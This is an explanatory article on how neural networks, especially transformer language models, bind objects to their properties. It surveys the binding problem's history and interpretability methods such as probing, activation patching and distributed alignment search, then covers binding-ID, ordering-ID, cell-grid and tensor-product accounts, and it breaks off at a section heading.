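# How neural networks represent which object has which property

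## What binding is and how it is studied inside a network

In neural networks, binding means representing which properties belong to which object, not just which properties are present. A neural network turns its input into vectors (lists of numbers) and transforms them layer by layer to produce an output. When the input describes or shows several objects, these vectors have to keep each object's properties together. Otherwise, the network cannot reliably report the colour of a square, even if it has represented every colour and shape. Psychologists and neuroscientists identified the same problem in brains decades before language models existed, and their name for it, the binding problem, is still used.

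Take two scenes. The first holds a red square and a blue circle, the second a red circle and a blue square. Give each feature a vector of its own:

- red = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- blue = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- square = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- circle = (0, 0, 0, 1)

A network could represent a scene by adding the vectors of everything in it. A red square and a blue circle would then give red + square + blue + circle = (1, 1, 1, 1). A red circle and a blue square would give the same total, so no later stage of the network could recover the scene from it. Longer vectors, or vectors with other values, would not help, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The ambiguity arises only with two or more objects, since red + square alone can only be a red square.

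Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, make the same point with animals. If a network represents a scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, a duck perched on a capybara gets the same representation as a capybara perched on a duck. This problem matters because a growing body of evidence suggests that networks store much of their information about an input as weighted sums of feature vectors.

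Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) define the two kinds of description exactly in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*. The feature code of a scene has one entry per feature, which is 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the scene and 0 if it does not. The object code has one entry per possible object, defined as a conjunction of features such as red-and-square, and the entry is 1 if that object occurs in the scene and 0 if it does not.

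| Scene | Feature code (red, blue, square, circle) | Object code (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) |
|---|---|---|
| red square, blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| red square, red circle, blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |

The object code determines the feature code, but not vice versa. For example, two colours and two shapes allow four objects and sixteen possible sets of objects, seven of which share the feature code 1, 1, 1, 1. Binding means specifying the object code. This definition leaves open what form the network's vectors take. It also depends on the level of description, since "human" can be a feature in one analysis and an object with its own features in another. Location can also count as a feature, and it is often the only one that separates two otherwise identical objects. Huang and colleagues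 use these definitions to measure how much information, in bits, a representation carries about the object code.

### The problem before language models

An early version of the puzzle comes from Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 book on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. In Christoph von der Malsburg's retelling in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, a visual system has just four neurons. One responds to a triangle, one to a square, one to anything in the upper half of the visual field, and one to anything in the lower half. An output neuron is meant to detect a square in the upper half, and it fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. When a triangle appears above a square, all four neurons are active, so the detector fires even though the square is in the lower half.

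People make errors of this kind as well. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that the visual system registers features such as colour and orientation early and in parallel across the whole field. Focused attention then moves from location to location and joins the features into objects. In one experiment, six people searched for a target on cards of 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters, where the other letters were brown Ts and green Xs. When the target was a green T, which differed from the other letters only in its combination of colour and shape, search time rose linearly with the number of letters, at a rate they estimated at about 60 milliseconds per item scanned. When the target was a blue letter or an S, which a single feature distinguished, each additional letter added only about 3 milliseconds on cards that contained the target.

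The theory predicts that people will combine features wrongly when attention cannot reach each object in turn. Treisman and Gelade call such errors illusory conjunctions, such as seeing a green rose and a red vase when the rose is red and the vase grey. In one of the experiments in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (Treisman and Schmidt, 1982), observers saw three coloured letters between two black digits and had to name the digits first. They then often reported one letter in another's colour. Lack of attention may not be the cause. *Demystifying visual awareness* offers a more mundane explanation: the double task is too complex to do all at once, the experimenters adjusted the display time until errors appeared, and swapping features is among the most obvious errors to make.

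Von der Malsburg (1981), in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, traced the difficulties of conventional brain theory to its lack of a way to express that two active cells stand for parts of the same object. One could add a cell for every combination of features, but combinations multiply far faster than features do (ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes make thirty features and a thousand conjunctions). He proposed instead that cells that fire in synchrony belong together. Such groups can form instantly, but only a few fit into a fraction of a second because they have to fire at different times. Standard language models have no firing times to synchronise, so they can't use this solution, but his first requirement for any binding mechanism still applies to them, which is that it must produce a new grouping for every new scene.

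The cognitive science version comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with neural networks. Suppose a network represents the belief that John loves Mary by activating the features John-as-agent, loves and Mary-as-patient. Adding the belief that Bill hates Sally activates Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient. But the same six features would also represent John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary. Marking who acts and who undergoes the action does not help, because nothing in the set records which action. Finer features, such as agent-of-loving-Mary, would fix this case, but the network would need roughly as many primitive features as a language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that minds need symbols built out of reusable parts. They allowed that a network could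 have these by implementing a classical symbol-processing machine, but they thought this gave up what was distinctive about connectionism.

This was an argument about representations. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, observe that most later benchmarks framed as replies to it test behaviour instead, which is not a reliable guide to representations. A network may get the answers right by a shortcut that needs no structure, or it may hold well-structured representations and still fail because some later component does not use them.

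Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) reviewed this work in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* and argued that the binding problem is why neural networks fail to generalise as people do. They divided it into forming entities out of raw input (segregation), keeping the information about each entity separate (representation) and using the entities for new inferences (composition). They held that existing networks could not bind flexibly, largely because training fixes the routes along which information travels. Later evidence only partly supports this. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, reported a binding mechanism in every sufficiently large model of two language-model families, Pythia and LLaMA, so the question for language models is now how they bind rather than whether they do. Models that take images, however, still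 mix up objects in crowded scenes.

### Where the information sits in a transformer

Nearly all the networks in this research are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into pieces, which are tokens (words or fragments of words) for text and small square patches for images. At every layer it computes a vector for each piece, called that piece's activation at that layer. Each layer takes the piece's running vector, the residual stream, and adds its own result to it, so a much later layer can use what an early layer added. Wattenberg and Viégas adopt the description of the residual stream as a communication channel between layers.

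Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value vector it adds to the first token's residual stream. (Apart from the name, this has little to do with Treisman's focused attention.) In the language models discussed here, a token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens, so in "a blue circle and a red square", "square" can take in information from "red" but not the reverse. Because the matches depend on the input, the paths that information takes change from one text to the next even though the weights stay fixed. This provides some of the flexibility that Greff and colleagues found lacking in ordinary networks.

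Because each token has its own vector, the four features of the two-scene example need not all end up in one vector. The information about which features belong together may be in a single activation or in the relations between the activations of several tokens, and an experimenter who checks only one of these can miss it.

### Probes, interchange interventions and DAS

Give a language model the text "There is a blue circle and a red square. The square is", and a competent one continues with "red". Somewhere between input and output it has connected the square with its colour. One way to find out where is to train a probe, a small model that reads a given fact from the network's activations. The experimenter runs many such texts with varying colours through the network and collects the activation *h* at the word "square" in the first sentence, at some chosen layer. A linear probe computes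 a score for each colour *c*,

score(*c*) = *w*<sub>c</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>c</sub>,

where training sets the weights *w*<sub>c</sub> and *b*<sub>c</sub>, and its prediction is the colour with the highest score. If the predictions hold up on texts outside the training set, the colour is decodable from that activation. For a claim about binding the texts should include swapped pairs, here "a red circle and a blue square" beside "a blue circle and a red square". Both colours have then occurred by the time the network reaches "square", and a probe that detects only which colours are present can do no better than guess.

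An interchange intervention, or activation patching, changes the network's computation instead of just reading it. The experimenter runs the model on a second prompt, "There is a blue circle and a green square. The square is", copies the activation at the first "square" into the same place in the original run, and then runs the remaining layers. The original prompt still describes a red square. If the model now continues with "green", the copied activation carried the colour and the later layers used it to produce the answer. If it still continues with "red", the later layers got the colour from somewhere else, perhaps directly from the word "red". A companion test asks about the circle, whose colour should stay blue after the swap. Each hypothesis about the network predicts an output for every such swap, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that match the prediction.

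Copying a whole activation is crude, however. The vector at "square" holds the colour, but also the shape, the position of the word and a good deal else, and all of it travels together. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part that matters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis, and in its usual form the procedure runs as follows:

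1. Multiply the activations from both runs by the same orthogonal matrix *R*, which amounts to a rotation of the space.
2. Overwrite the first *k* entries of the original run's rotated vector with those from the other run, and leave the rest alone.
3. Rotate back and let the network continue.

Training adjusts *R*, with the network's weights frozen, until the outputs match the hypothesis's predictions as often as possible. The experimenter then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of runs. The *k* directions that *R* picks out form a subspace. If the hypothesis is right, that subspace encodes the colour and little else.

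A toy network with two neurons shows why the rotation matters. Let *a* be +1 for red and −1 for green, let *b* be +1 for square and −1 for circle, and let the neurons compute *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. A red square gives (2, 0) and a green circle gives (−2, 0). Suppose we want to turn the red square into a green square by copying the circle's colour. Copying a single neuron fails because each neuron depends on both colour and shape. Copying the first produces a green circle, and copying the second changes nothing. Copying the component along the direction (1, 1), which depends only on colour, gives (0, −2), the code for a green square.

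*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which proposed DAS, tested it on two tasks with an obvious step-by-step solution. DAS did at least as well as the best neuron-by-neuron match found by brute-force search, and it found an alignment with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The experimenter still had to find the right subspace size by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a variant that also learns the size, and applied it to the language model Alpaca. How much this kind of search can mislead is disputed.

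### Decodable information and used information

A probe tests whether information can be decoded from an activation, while an intervention tests whether the network uses that information, by changing it in the activation and checking whether the output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks from within, mentions that a probe can find leftovers of earlier processing that no later step uses.

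The gap between a probe's accuracy and the network's own accuracy can be arbitrarily wide. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) constructs a minimal case. The right answer *Z* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the network's last activation equals *Z*. The network scores candidate 0 at 0 and candidate 1 at *Z* − 2, which is either −2 or −1, so it always picks candidate 0. It is therefore right half the time, which is chance level, while a probe on its last activation would always be right.

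Real models can also give a wrong answer when the right one can be decoded from their final layer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on a model's final layer, using only trials on which the model had output the wrong candidate. In one setting the probe recovered the right candidate in 73.9% of those trials, 37 times the chance rate. An earlier method, amnesic probing, directly tests whether a model uses the information a probe has found, by removing that information and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the method's 2021 results showed that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the information matters for the task.

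*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probing and patching can disagree in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching activations from the image regions that show the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily from the same regions, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. A poor probe score therefore does not prove that an activation is irrelevant, and a successful patch does not show whether the activation carried the count itself or an intermediate signal used to compute it. A claim that a network binds red to the square by a particular mechanism needs evidence from both probing and patching.

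### Four accounts of binding

Researchers have proposed four accounts of how trained networks bind objects to their properties, or fail to. In the first, which Feng and Steinhardt report for language models, the network attaches matching tags to an object and its property. These tags are vectors that mark the two as belonging together and carry no content of their own. In the second, the network multiplies the property's vector by a vector for the object or its place in the scene, then adds together the products for all the pairs. *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures* (2022) works out the best multiplication for this approach. In the third, nothing joins the pair beforehand, and attention retrieves the property from its place in the text when a question about the object comes up. In the fourth, which mainly concerns image encoders, the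 network holds only a list of features and never binds them.

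## The view that an object and its properties carry matching tags

Suppose a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and a language model then answers correctly that Bob lives in Bangkok. It must have kept Bob together with Thailand and apart from France. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model numbers the pairs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and adds a vector for that number to both members of the pair. The activations at the names and the countries would then be sums:

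entity *e* in pair *k*: *f*<sub>E</sub>(*e*) + *b*<sub>E</sub>(*k*)

attribute *a* in pair *k*: *f*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(*k*)

The *f* terms hold the content, such as "Bob" or "Thailand". The *b* terms are the tags, called binding IDs, and depend only on the pair's number. An entity's tag and its attribute's tag can be different vectors, as long as later layers link *b*<sub>E</sub>(1) to *b*<sub>A</sub>(1). When a question mentions Bob, the model would retrieve the country whose tag is linked to Bob's.

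If the formulas are right, activations should be interchangeable between texts, a property Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. The activation at "France" would hold only the content France and the tag of pair 0. Overwriting it with the activation at the first country of another text, say Italy, should make the model place Alice in Rome and still place Bob in Bangkok. They tried such swaps on LLaMA-30b, and its answers matched the prediction. When they also overwrote the name, the model answered a question about the new name with the new city, and for a question about the old name it gave every city roughly equal probability. They held the other activations fixed during each swap, so the experiment shows how the model uses stored bindings but not how it creates them.

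The position of the activations in the text should also make no difference. LLaMA and Pythia models apply a token's position separately inside each attention layer rather than storing it in the residual stream, so an experimenter can change where a token appears to be without changing its activation. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the positions of the two names until they had swapped, then did the same with the two countries. The answers hardly changed, though they should have switched if the models used position to match names with countries. Countries became somewhat more probable when they moved later in the text, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards recent tokens and correct for it in the accuracies below.

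### Swapping tags by addition and subtraction

The formulas also say how to swap two tags without touching the content. Take the average activation at the second country over many texts and subtract the average activation at the first. The countries themselves average out, which leaves Δ = *b*<sub>A</sub>(1) − *b*<sub>A</sub>(0). Adding Δ to the activation at "France" gives

*f*<sub>A</sub>(France) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(0) + Δ = *f*<sub>A</sub>(France) + *b*<sub>A</sub>(1),

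which is France with the tag of Bob's pair. Subtracting Δ at "Thailand" gives Thailand the tag of Alice's pair. The model should now place Bob in Paris and Alice in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the differences from 500 samples and measured how often LLaMA-30b still answered according to the original text, so an accuracy of 0 means a complete swap.

| Intervention | Question about first person | Question about second person |
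|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| swap the attributes' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| swap the entities' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is the most convincing. Either edit alone reverses nearly every answer, but the two together restore the original answers, which would not happen if the edits merely damaged the activations. The swapped bindings also affect further reasoning. In a harder task, LLaMA-65b had to work out someone's city from the country and then look up which colour the resident of that city likes. It was right 73% to 79% of the time, and swapping either set of tags cut this to between 24% and 28%, about what a full swap would produce.

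The model can use tags other than its default ones. On LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between the two pairs' tags, which reduced the model's accuracy to chance, and then added new tags made by mixing the original differences in various proportions. The model answered well whenever the two pairs' new tags were far enough apart, even with negative proportions, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when they were close together. Tags therefore seem to fill a continuous subspace in which distance determines how easily the model can distinguish two pairs. Adding random directions outside this subspace has no effect.

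Tags also carry over between tasks. With three people and three countries, adding back the task's own tag differences gave 88% accuracy, where chance is 33%. Differences taken from sentences that name all the people first and then all the countries gave 87%, so the tag does not just mark words that share a sentence. Differences from texts about favourite foods gave 80%, and those from texts about coloured shapes gave 71%. With biographies, whose attributes run over many tokens, accuracy was only 47%. In both the Pythia and LLaMA families, the swaps worked better in larger models.

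Feng and Steinhardt found one task that does not work through matching tags. They gave Tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, a review to classify and two lettered options. One prompt listed "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive", and the other swapped the letters. Negative came first in both, so on the tag account each option word's activations should be interchangeable between the prompts. But copying the activations at the end of each option word, and at the space after it, from one prompt to the other was almost enough to reverse the model's choice of letter. Each option's activations apparently contained the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, so a model may bind in different ways depending on the format of the text.

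### Whether the tag is just the order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt numbered the pairs in the order the text gives them, so their averages would include any systematic difference between the first pair and the second, most obviously the order itself. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for order information directly. Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and so on) and ended with a prompt like "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in that prompt and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes lined up along one direction by order of mention, regardless of their letters. They call this order index the ordering ID.

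They then pushed the activation of the first box along that direction in equal steps. In one text, the answer for Box Z changed from coffee to stone after one step and to map after two. Further steps gave map again, then string, watch and meat. An answer can repeat because each place in the order covers a range of values, and one step may not leave that range. An object's logit is the score the model gives it as a possible next token, before turning scores into probabilities. Averaged over many texts, each object's logit peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place in the list. They found the same kind of subspace in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In Float-7B, a fine-tuned model that tracks entities better, a step of about the same size changed the logits about twice as much as in Llama2-7B.

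At first sight this contradicts position independence, because later entities also stand later in the text. But order of mention and token position can come apart, and Dai and colleagues separated them in three ways:

- They put filler such as "I see that" in front of the text, which moves every box further along and leaves the order alone. The value along the order direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.
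- They repeated a fixed sentence about one box a varying number of times, so that boxes with different places in the order stood at the same token position. The boxes still lined up by order.
- They inserted a run of "ah, ah, ah" after the first pair. If a step along the direction meant a step in token position, it should now have pointed to one of the interjections. It still gave the second object.

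The position experiment also intervened after the model had assigned its tags. Feng and Steinhardt moved activations that the model had already computed, so each one kept its tag. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that the model assigns tags by order of introduction and then matches them regardless of position. However, order alone becomes unreliable in a long list, and objects in an image have no order of introduction, so their tags would have to depend on location instead.

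The model seems to number items whether or not the text relates them, so an order index is not the same as a binding. Dai and colleagues rewrote their texts so that the objects and boxes appeared in the same order with nothing connecting them, as in a text that mentions an apple and, elsewhere, Box E. The order values of each object and the corresponding box were nearly as strongly correlated as before. Matching the numbers gives the right answer when every object has its own box, but the numbers no longer coincide when several objects share one. Even then, related items tended to lie closer together along the order direction than unrelated ones. The 2024 study examined only the activations in the final prompt, so it does not show how the model assigns the numbers while it processes the text.

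### A grid of cells for entities and relations

A tag meaning "second pair" is enough when each entity has one attribute, but most texts give each entity several. Feng and Steinhardt tested statements with three terms, such as a person, a country and a hobby, and their swaps worked almost perfectly. But in each test the two statements shared a term (both people came from Italy, for example), so the model again had to distinguish only two pairs.

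Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, took on the fuller case. Their texts introduce three entities and give each of them an attribute under four relations. One of them contains these facts:

| | 1: manufactured in | 2: designed in | 3: exported to | 4: banned in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: boot | Mexico | Jordan | Turkey | India |
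| 2: radio | Japan | Brazil | France | Canada |
| 3: chair | Sweden | Argentina | Australia | Spain |

The language model GPT-4o-mini rewrote the facts as short stories, 1,000 in each of five domains. Each attribute has two indices, which number its entity and its relation by order of introduction. For example, Mexico is at [1,1] and Japan is at [2,1]. The hypothesis is that a model stores each attribute in a grid, in the cell given by its two indices, and that a question about the text picks out a cell.

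Dai and colleagues found the grid using partial least squares. Unlike principal component analysis, which ignores labels, this method finds the few directions in which activations and their labels, here the two indices, vary together most strongly. The result is a matrix *W* that reduces an activation *h* of 4,096 numbers to a handful of coordinates *Wh*. At layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct, two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly, and Qwen3-8B gave similar results. Random labels served as a control. Plotted on the first two directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities changing along one axis and relations along the other. The grid reflects the order of the indices rather than their numerical values, since the method worked nearly as well after the indices 1, 2, 3, 4 were relabelled as 1, 5, 30, 100.

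To check whether the grid simply reflects the positions of words in the story, the researchers left the first entity's relations in order and shuffled those of the second and third. The relation index follows the first entity's order, so it no longer matched the order of the words. A matrix fitted to the shuffled stories still predicted the indices in the original ones with an *R*² of around 0.8, and vice versa. (*R*² is the share of the variation in the indices that the prediction accounts for, with 1 being perfect.) The researchers also built thirteen patterns in which entities had different and incomplete sets of relations. *R*² stayed around 0.95 when they fitted and tested a matrix on the same pattern.

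The relation index does not quite fit the definition of a tag, however, because a pure tag would carry no information about what a relation means. In one set of stories, Bob works as one thing, serves as another, hates being a third and dislikes being a fourth. The attributes of relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", lay close together in the subspace. Their coordinates therefore carry some information about meaning as well as the order in which the relations appear.

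### Moving an attribute from one cell to another

To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues moved attributes around in it. If *p* is a target point in the grid, the edited activation is

*h*\* = *h* + α*W*<sup>T</sup>(*p* − *Wh*),

where α sets the size of the step. Take Mexico, the boot's country of manufacture, and move it to the radio's cell. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that *W* has two rows of unit length at right angles, the first for entities and the second for relations, and that Mexico starts at *Wh* = (1.1, 0.9), near the centre of cell [1,1]. The centre of cell [2,1] is *p* = (2, 1), so the difference is (0.9, 0.1). With α = 1, the edit adds 0.9 times the first row and 0.1 times the second to the activation, and the new coordinates are exactly (2, 1). The rest of the activation is unchanged, including whatever marks the word as Mexico.

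We can now ask the model where the boot comes from, using another product as an example: "given like chair to Sweden, boot to?" The experiment used this form of question because it never names the relation, so the model cannot answer by finding the same words in the story. On this account, "Sweden" supplies relation 1 and "boot" supplies entity 1, so the question points to cell [1,1]. Mexico is no longer in that cell, so its logit should fall. The same question about the radio points to [2,1], which now contains both Japan and Mexico. To swap the two countries cleanly, we would also have to move Japan to [1,1].

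Dai and colleagues ran this kind of edit on 50 texts, with 10,000 target points spread evenly over the plane of the first two directions. Each time, they recorded the moved attribute's logit as an answer to the question it had originally answered. The results divided the plane into regions, one for each cell. An attribute's logit was highest in the middle of its own region and fell smoothly towards the edges. In some domains a few regions were missing, which they put down partly to reducing the subspace to two dimensions.

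This map is weaker evidence than it looks. A target at the attribute's own starting point leaves the activation unchanged, so if larger edits simply do more damage, every attribute will score best near its own cell and the plane will divide into regions anyway. The paper gives α = −0.4 for the sweep, and by the formula a negative α pushes the activation away from the target, but the peaks would fall in the same places whether the edit pushed toward the target or away from it.

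A control with random directions partly answers this objection. Dai and colleagues exaggerated each attribute's coordinates by adding α*W*<sup>T</sup>*Wh* to its activation, and the model's accuracy dropped sharply as α grew. When they added the same coordinates along random directions instead, accuracy barely changed. The drop in accuracy therefore depends on which subspace is edited, not only on the size of the edit.

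The best evidence that the cells work as addresses comes from edits to the question. Shifting by one step either the relation index at the example's attribute or the entity index at the entity asked about lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the attribute in the neighbouring cell. General damage would explain the fall, but not why the logit of that particular attribute rose. Editing either index at the last token of the question had the same effect, as expected if the two indices are combined there to specify a cell.

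The matrix *W* can also be used to monitor a model. In texts where a CEO is female and a nurse male, applying *W* to Tulu-2-13B's activation at "female" identified the right person 94% of the time. Asking the model directly worked only about 56% of the time, and propositional probes, a related method, were right somewhat less often than *W*. All but one of the experiments used synthetic stories. In the exception, which used real documents, *W* recovered the indices better the more a document resembled those used to fit it.

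### Translation vectors between contexts

A matrix fitted to stories about products and countries often failed on stories about people and jobs. Dai and colleagues suggest that the grid has the same form in each domain but sits in a different place. If so, a translation vector should carry one grid onto the other. They computed it as the average difference between the activations in the two domains for the same cell:

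Δ(*i*, *j*) = average of *h*<sub>1</sub>(*i*, *j*) − *h*<sub>2</sub>(*i*, *j*),

where *i* is the entity index and *j* the relation index. After they added Δ to the activations from domain 2, the matrix from domain 1 predicted their indices much better. Random vectors did worse, and so did a learned linear map between the domains.

They explain this by treating an activation as the sum of an index part and a subject-matter part, whose directions are not at right angles. The coordinates *Wh* therefore contain some of the subject matter. A matrix fitted to one domain accounts for that domain's effect on the coordinates, but the effect is different in another domain, which makes the prediction less accurate. The translation vector corrects for the difference.

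But each cell has its own Δ, and you must already know the cell to choose the right one. Each Δ is constructed so that the translated activations in its cell have the same average as that cell in the other domain, so the predictions would improve even if the two grids had nothing in common. The paper partly checks for this by predicting the indices from the translation vector alone. This did worse than using the untranslated activations for some pairs of domains but better for others, so the vector probably carries index information. Using a single vector for all twelve cells would be a stricter test of whether the grid merely shifts between domains.

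### What makes tags emerge in training

No one designed these tags, so something in the architecture or training data must produce them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out which. Their main task is a pattern puzzle rather than a binding task. The network sees three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and must complete the second group in the same pattern. After "fish lamp lamp, tree door", the answer is "door". The third token of the first group plays role A or role B. At that token, Li and Webb subtracted the average activation for its role and added the average for the other role. The flip rate is how often the network then completed the other pattern. A high flip rate means the network uses a representation of the role that does not depend on the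 particular token.

| What they varied | Less diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| distinct training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| number of patterns (100 tokens) | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| tokens that only ever play one role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

The first row is not very informative, because the networks trained on few examples never learned to solve new puzzles. In the last row, where every token had a fixed role in training, the networks still scored near the ceiling on new puzzles of the same kind, but they did so by learning which tokens play which role. With a small vocabulary, they failed when Li and Webb reversed those roles. Networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens first solved the task by such statistics, and their flip rate rose sharply only much later in training. A far smaller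 network skipped that stage. With 50 tokens, its flip rate was already 96% when it first solved the task, compared with 0% for the standard network at the same point.

Architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb trained three altered transformers, each without one feature that might seem necessary for handling symbols, such as separate queries, keys and values. Two reached flip rates of 100% and the third reached about 90%. A multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, also reached 100% in all five runs, but it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

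They then tested binding with inputs that list two entities with their attributes and then repeat one entity. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, the network must answer "tall". This time they swapped the tag at the last token, which indicates the entity being asked about. To do this, they averaged the activations there separately for inputs that asked about the first entity and inputs that asked about the second, then subtracted one average and added the other. They estimated the averages on half of the entities and tested the swap on the other half, so it could not succeed by relying on particular entities. In both the transformer and the multilayer perceptron, the answer switched to the other entity's attribute every time. But with a vocabulary of only five tokens, it switched 23% of the time, and when each token served only as an entity or only as an attribute in training,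 it switched 44% of the time.

This result shows that the network computes which pair the question is about in a form that carries over to new entities. Li and Webb take it as evidence for binding IDs, but in their inputs the first attribute is always the second token and the second attribute is always the fourth. A signal to copy the fourth token would therefore pass the swap test just as well as a tag shared by Bob and "tall". Telling the two apart would require varying the positions, as the experiments on Llama2-7B did with filler words and interjections, or editing the tags on the attributes themselves.

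## The view that properties are bound by multiplying vectors

The tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky set out in 1990, binds by multiplication, whereas tags bind by addition. It multiplies the vector of each filler (a piece of content, such as red) by the vector of its role (the place the content occupies, such as the colour of the square), then adds up the products.

The multiplication here is the outer product. It turns two vectors into a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*-th number of the filler times the *j*-th number of the role. Let red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1), and let the roles be *s* = (1, 0) for the colour of the square and *c* = (0, 1) for the colour of the circle. With a semicolon between the rows of a matrix, the two scenes come out like this:

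| Scene | Colour of the square | Colour of the circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| red square, blue circle | red ⊗ *s* = [1 0; 0 0] | blue ⊗ *c* = [0 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] |
| red circle, blue square | blue ⊗ *s* = [0 0; 1 0] | red ⊗ *c* = [0 1; 0 0] | [0 1; 1 0] |

Both scenes contain the same fillers and roles, but the totals differ. This does not depend on using simple vectors, because the first total minus the second is always (red − blue) ⊗ (*s* − *c*), which is zero only if the two colours have the same vector or the two roles do.

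The roles depend on the subject matter. "The colour of the square" is ambiguous in a scene with two squares, so that scene needs roles like "the colour of object 1". For sentences, the roles might be subject, verb and object. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (Sun, Pagnucco and Song, 2024) uses roles such as floor colour, wall colour and object shape to describe pictures of an object in a room.

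### Getting a filler back out

To find the colour of the square, multiply the total *M* by the square's role vector:

*Ms* = red (*s* · *s*) + blue (*c* · *s*) = red × 1 + blue × 0 = red.

The blue term vanishes because the two roles are orthogonal, meaning their dot product is zero. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a model that uses such a matrix as its memory and retrieves stored items similarly.

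If the roles instead overlap, with *c* = (0.6, 0.8), the total for the red square and blue circle becomes [1 0; 0.6 0.8]. Multiplying it by *s* gives (1, 0.6), which is red plus 0.6 of blue. Each further pair would add its filler in proportion to the overlap between its role and *s*. According to *Attention as Binding* (2025), which treats attention keys as roles and values as fillers, attention has a similar weakness and binds best when the keys are nearly orthogonal.

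Multiplying *M* by *u* = (1, −0.75) instead removes the interference, because *u* has a dot product of 1 with *s* and 0 with *c*. The result is *Mu* = (1, 0), which is exactly red. Every role has an unbinding vector like this as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. This limits the number of exactly recoverable roles to the number of dimensions in the role vectors. When two role vectors are nearly parallel, their unbinding vectors are very long and magnify small errors in *M*.

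### Holographic reduced representations

A more practical difficulty is that the outer product of two vectors of 4,096 numbers has almost 17 million entries, too many to fit in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Wattenberg and Viégas describe much of the literature on these codes as a collection of tricks for getting around this problem.

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the 1990s, compress the matrix back to the length of the original vectors. They do it by circular convolution, which adds up the matrix's entries along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges. (In terms of frequencies this adds the phases of the two vectors, an operation that also matters for phase codes for position.) Two vectors (*x*₀, *x*₁) and (*y*₀, *y*₁) combine into

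(*x*₀*y*₀ + *x*₁*y*₁, *x*₀*y*₁ + *x*₁*y*₀).

With the original orthogonal vectors, a red square and a blue circle add up to (2, 0), while a red circle and a blue square add up to (0, 2), so the compressed code still distinguishes the two scenes. But two red squares also add up to (2, 0), because the code compresses four matrix entries into two numbers.

Long random vectors make exact collisions rare, but retrieval returns the right filler plus noise from all the other pairs. The usual remedy is to compare the result with every known filler and pick the closest. If the vectors have *n* random entries and a length of about 1, and the code holds *k* pairs, the right filler scores about 1 and the wrong ones scatter around 0 with a typical size of √(*k*/*n*). For 10 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, that size is 0.1, which is harmless. For 100 pairs it is 0.32, and a vocabulary of a few hundred fillers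 will then often contain a wrong one that scores higher than the right one.

### Why additive tags do not survive summation

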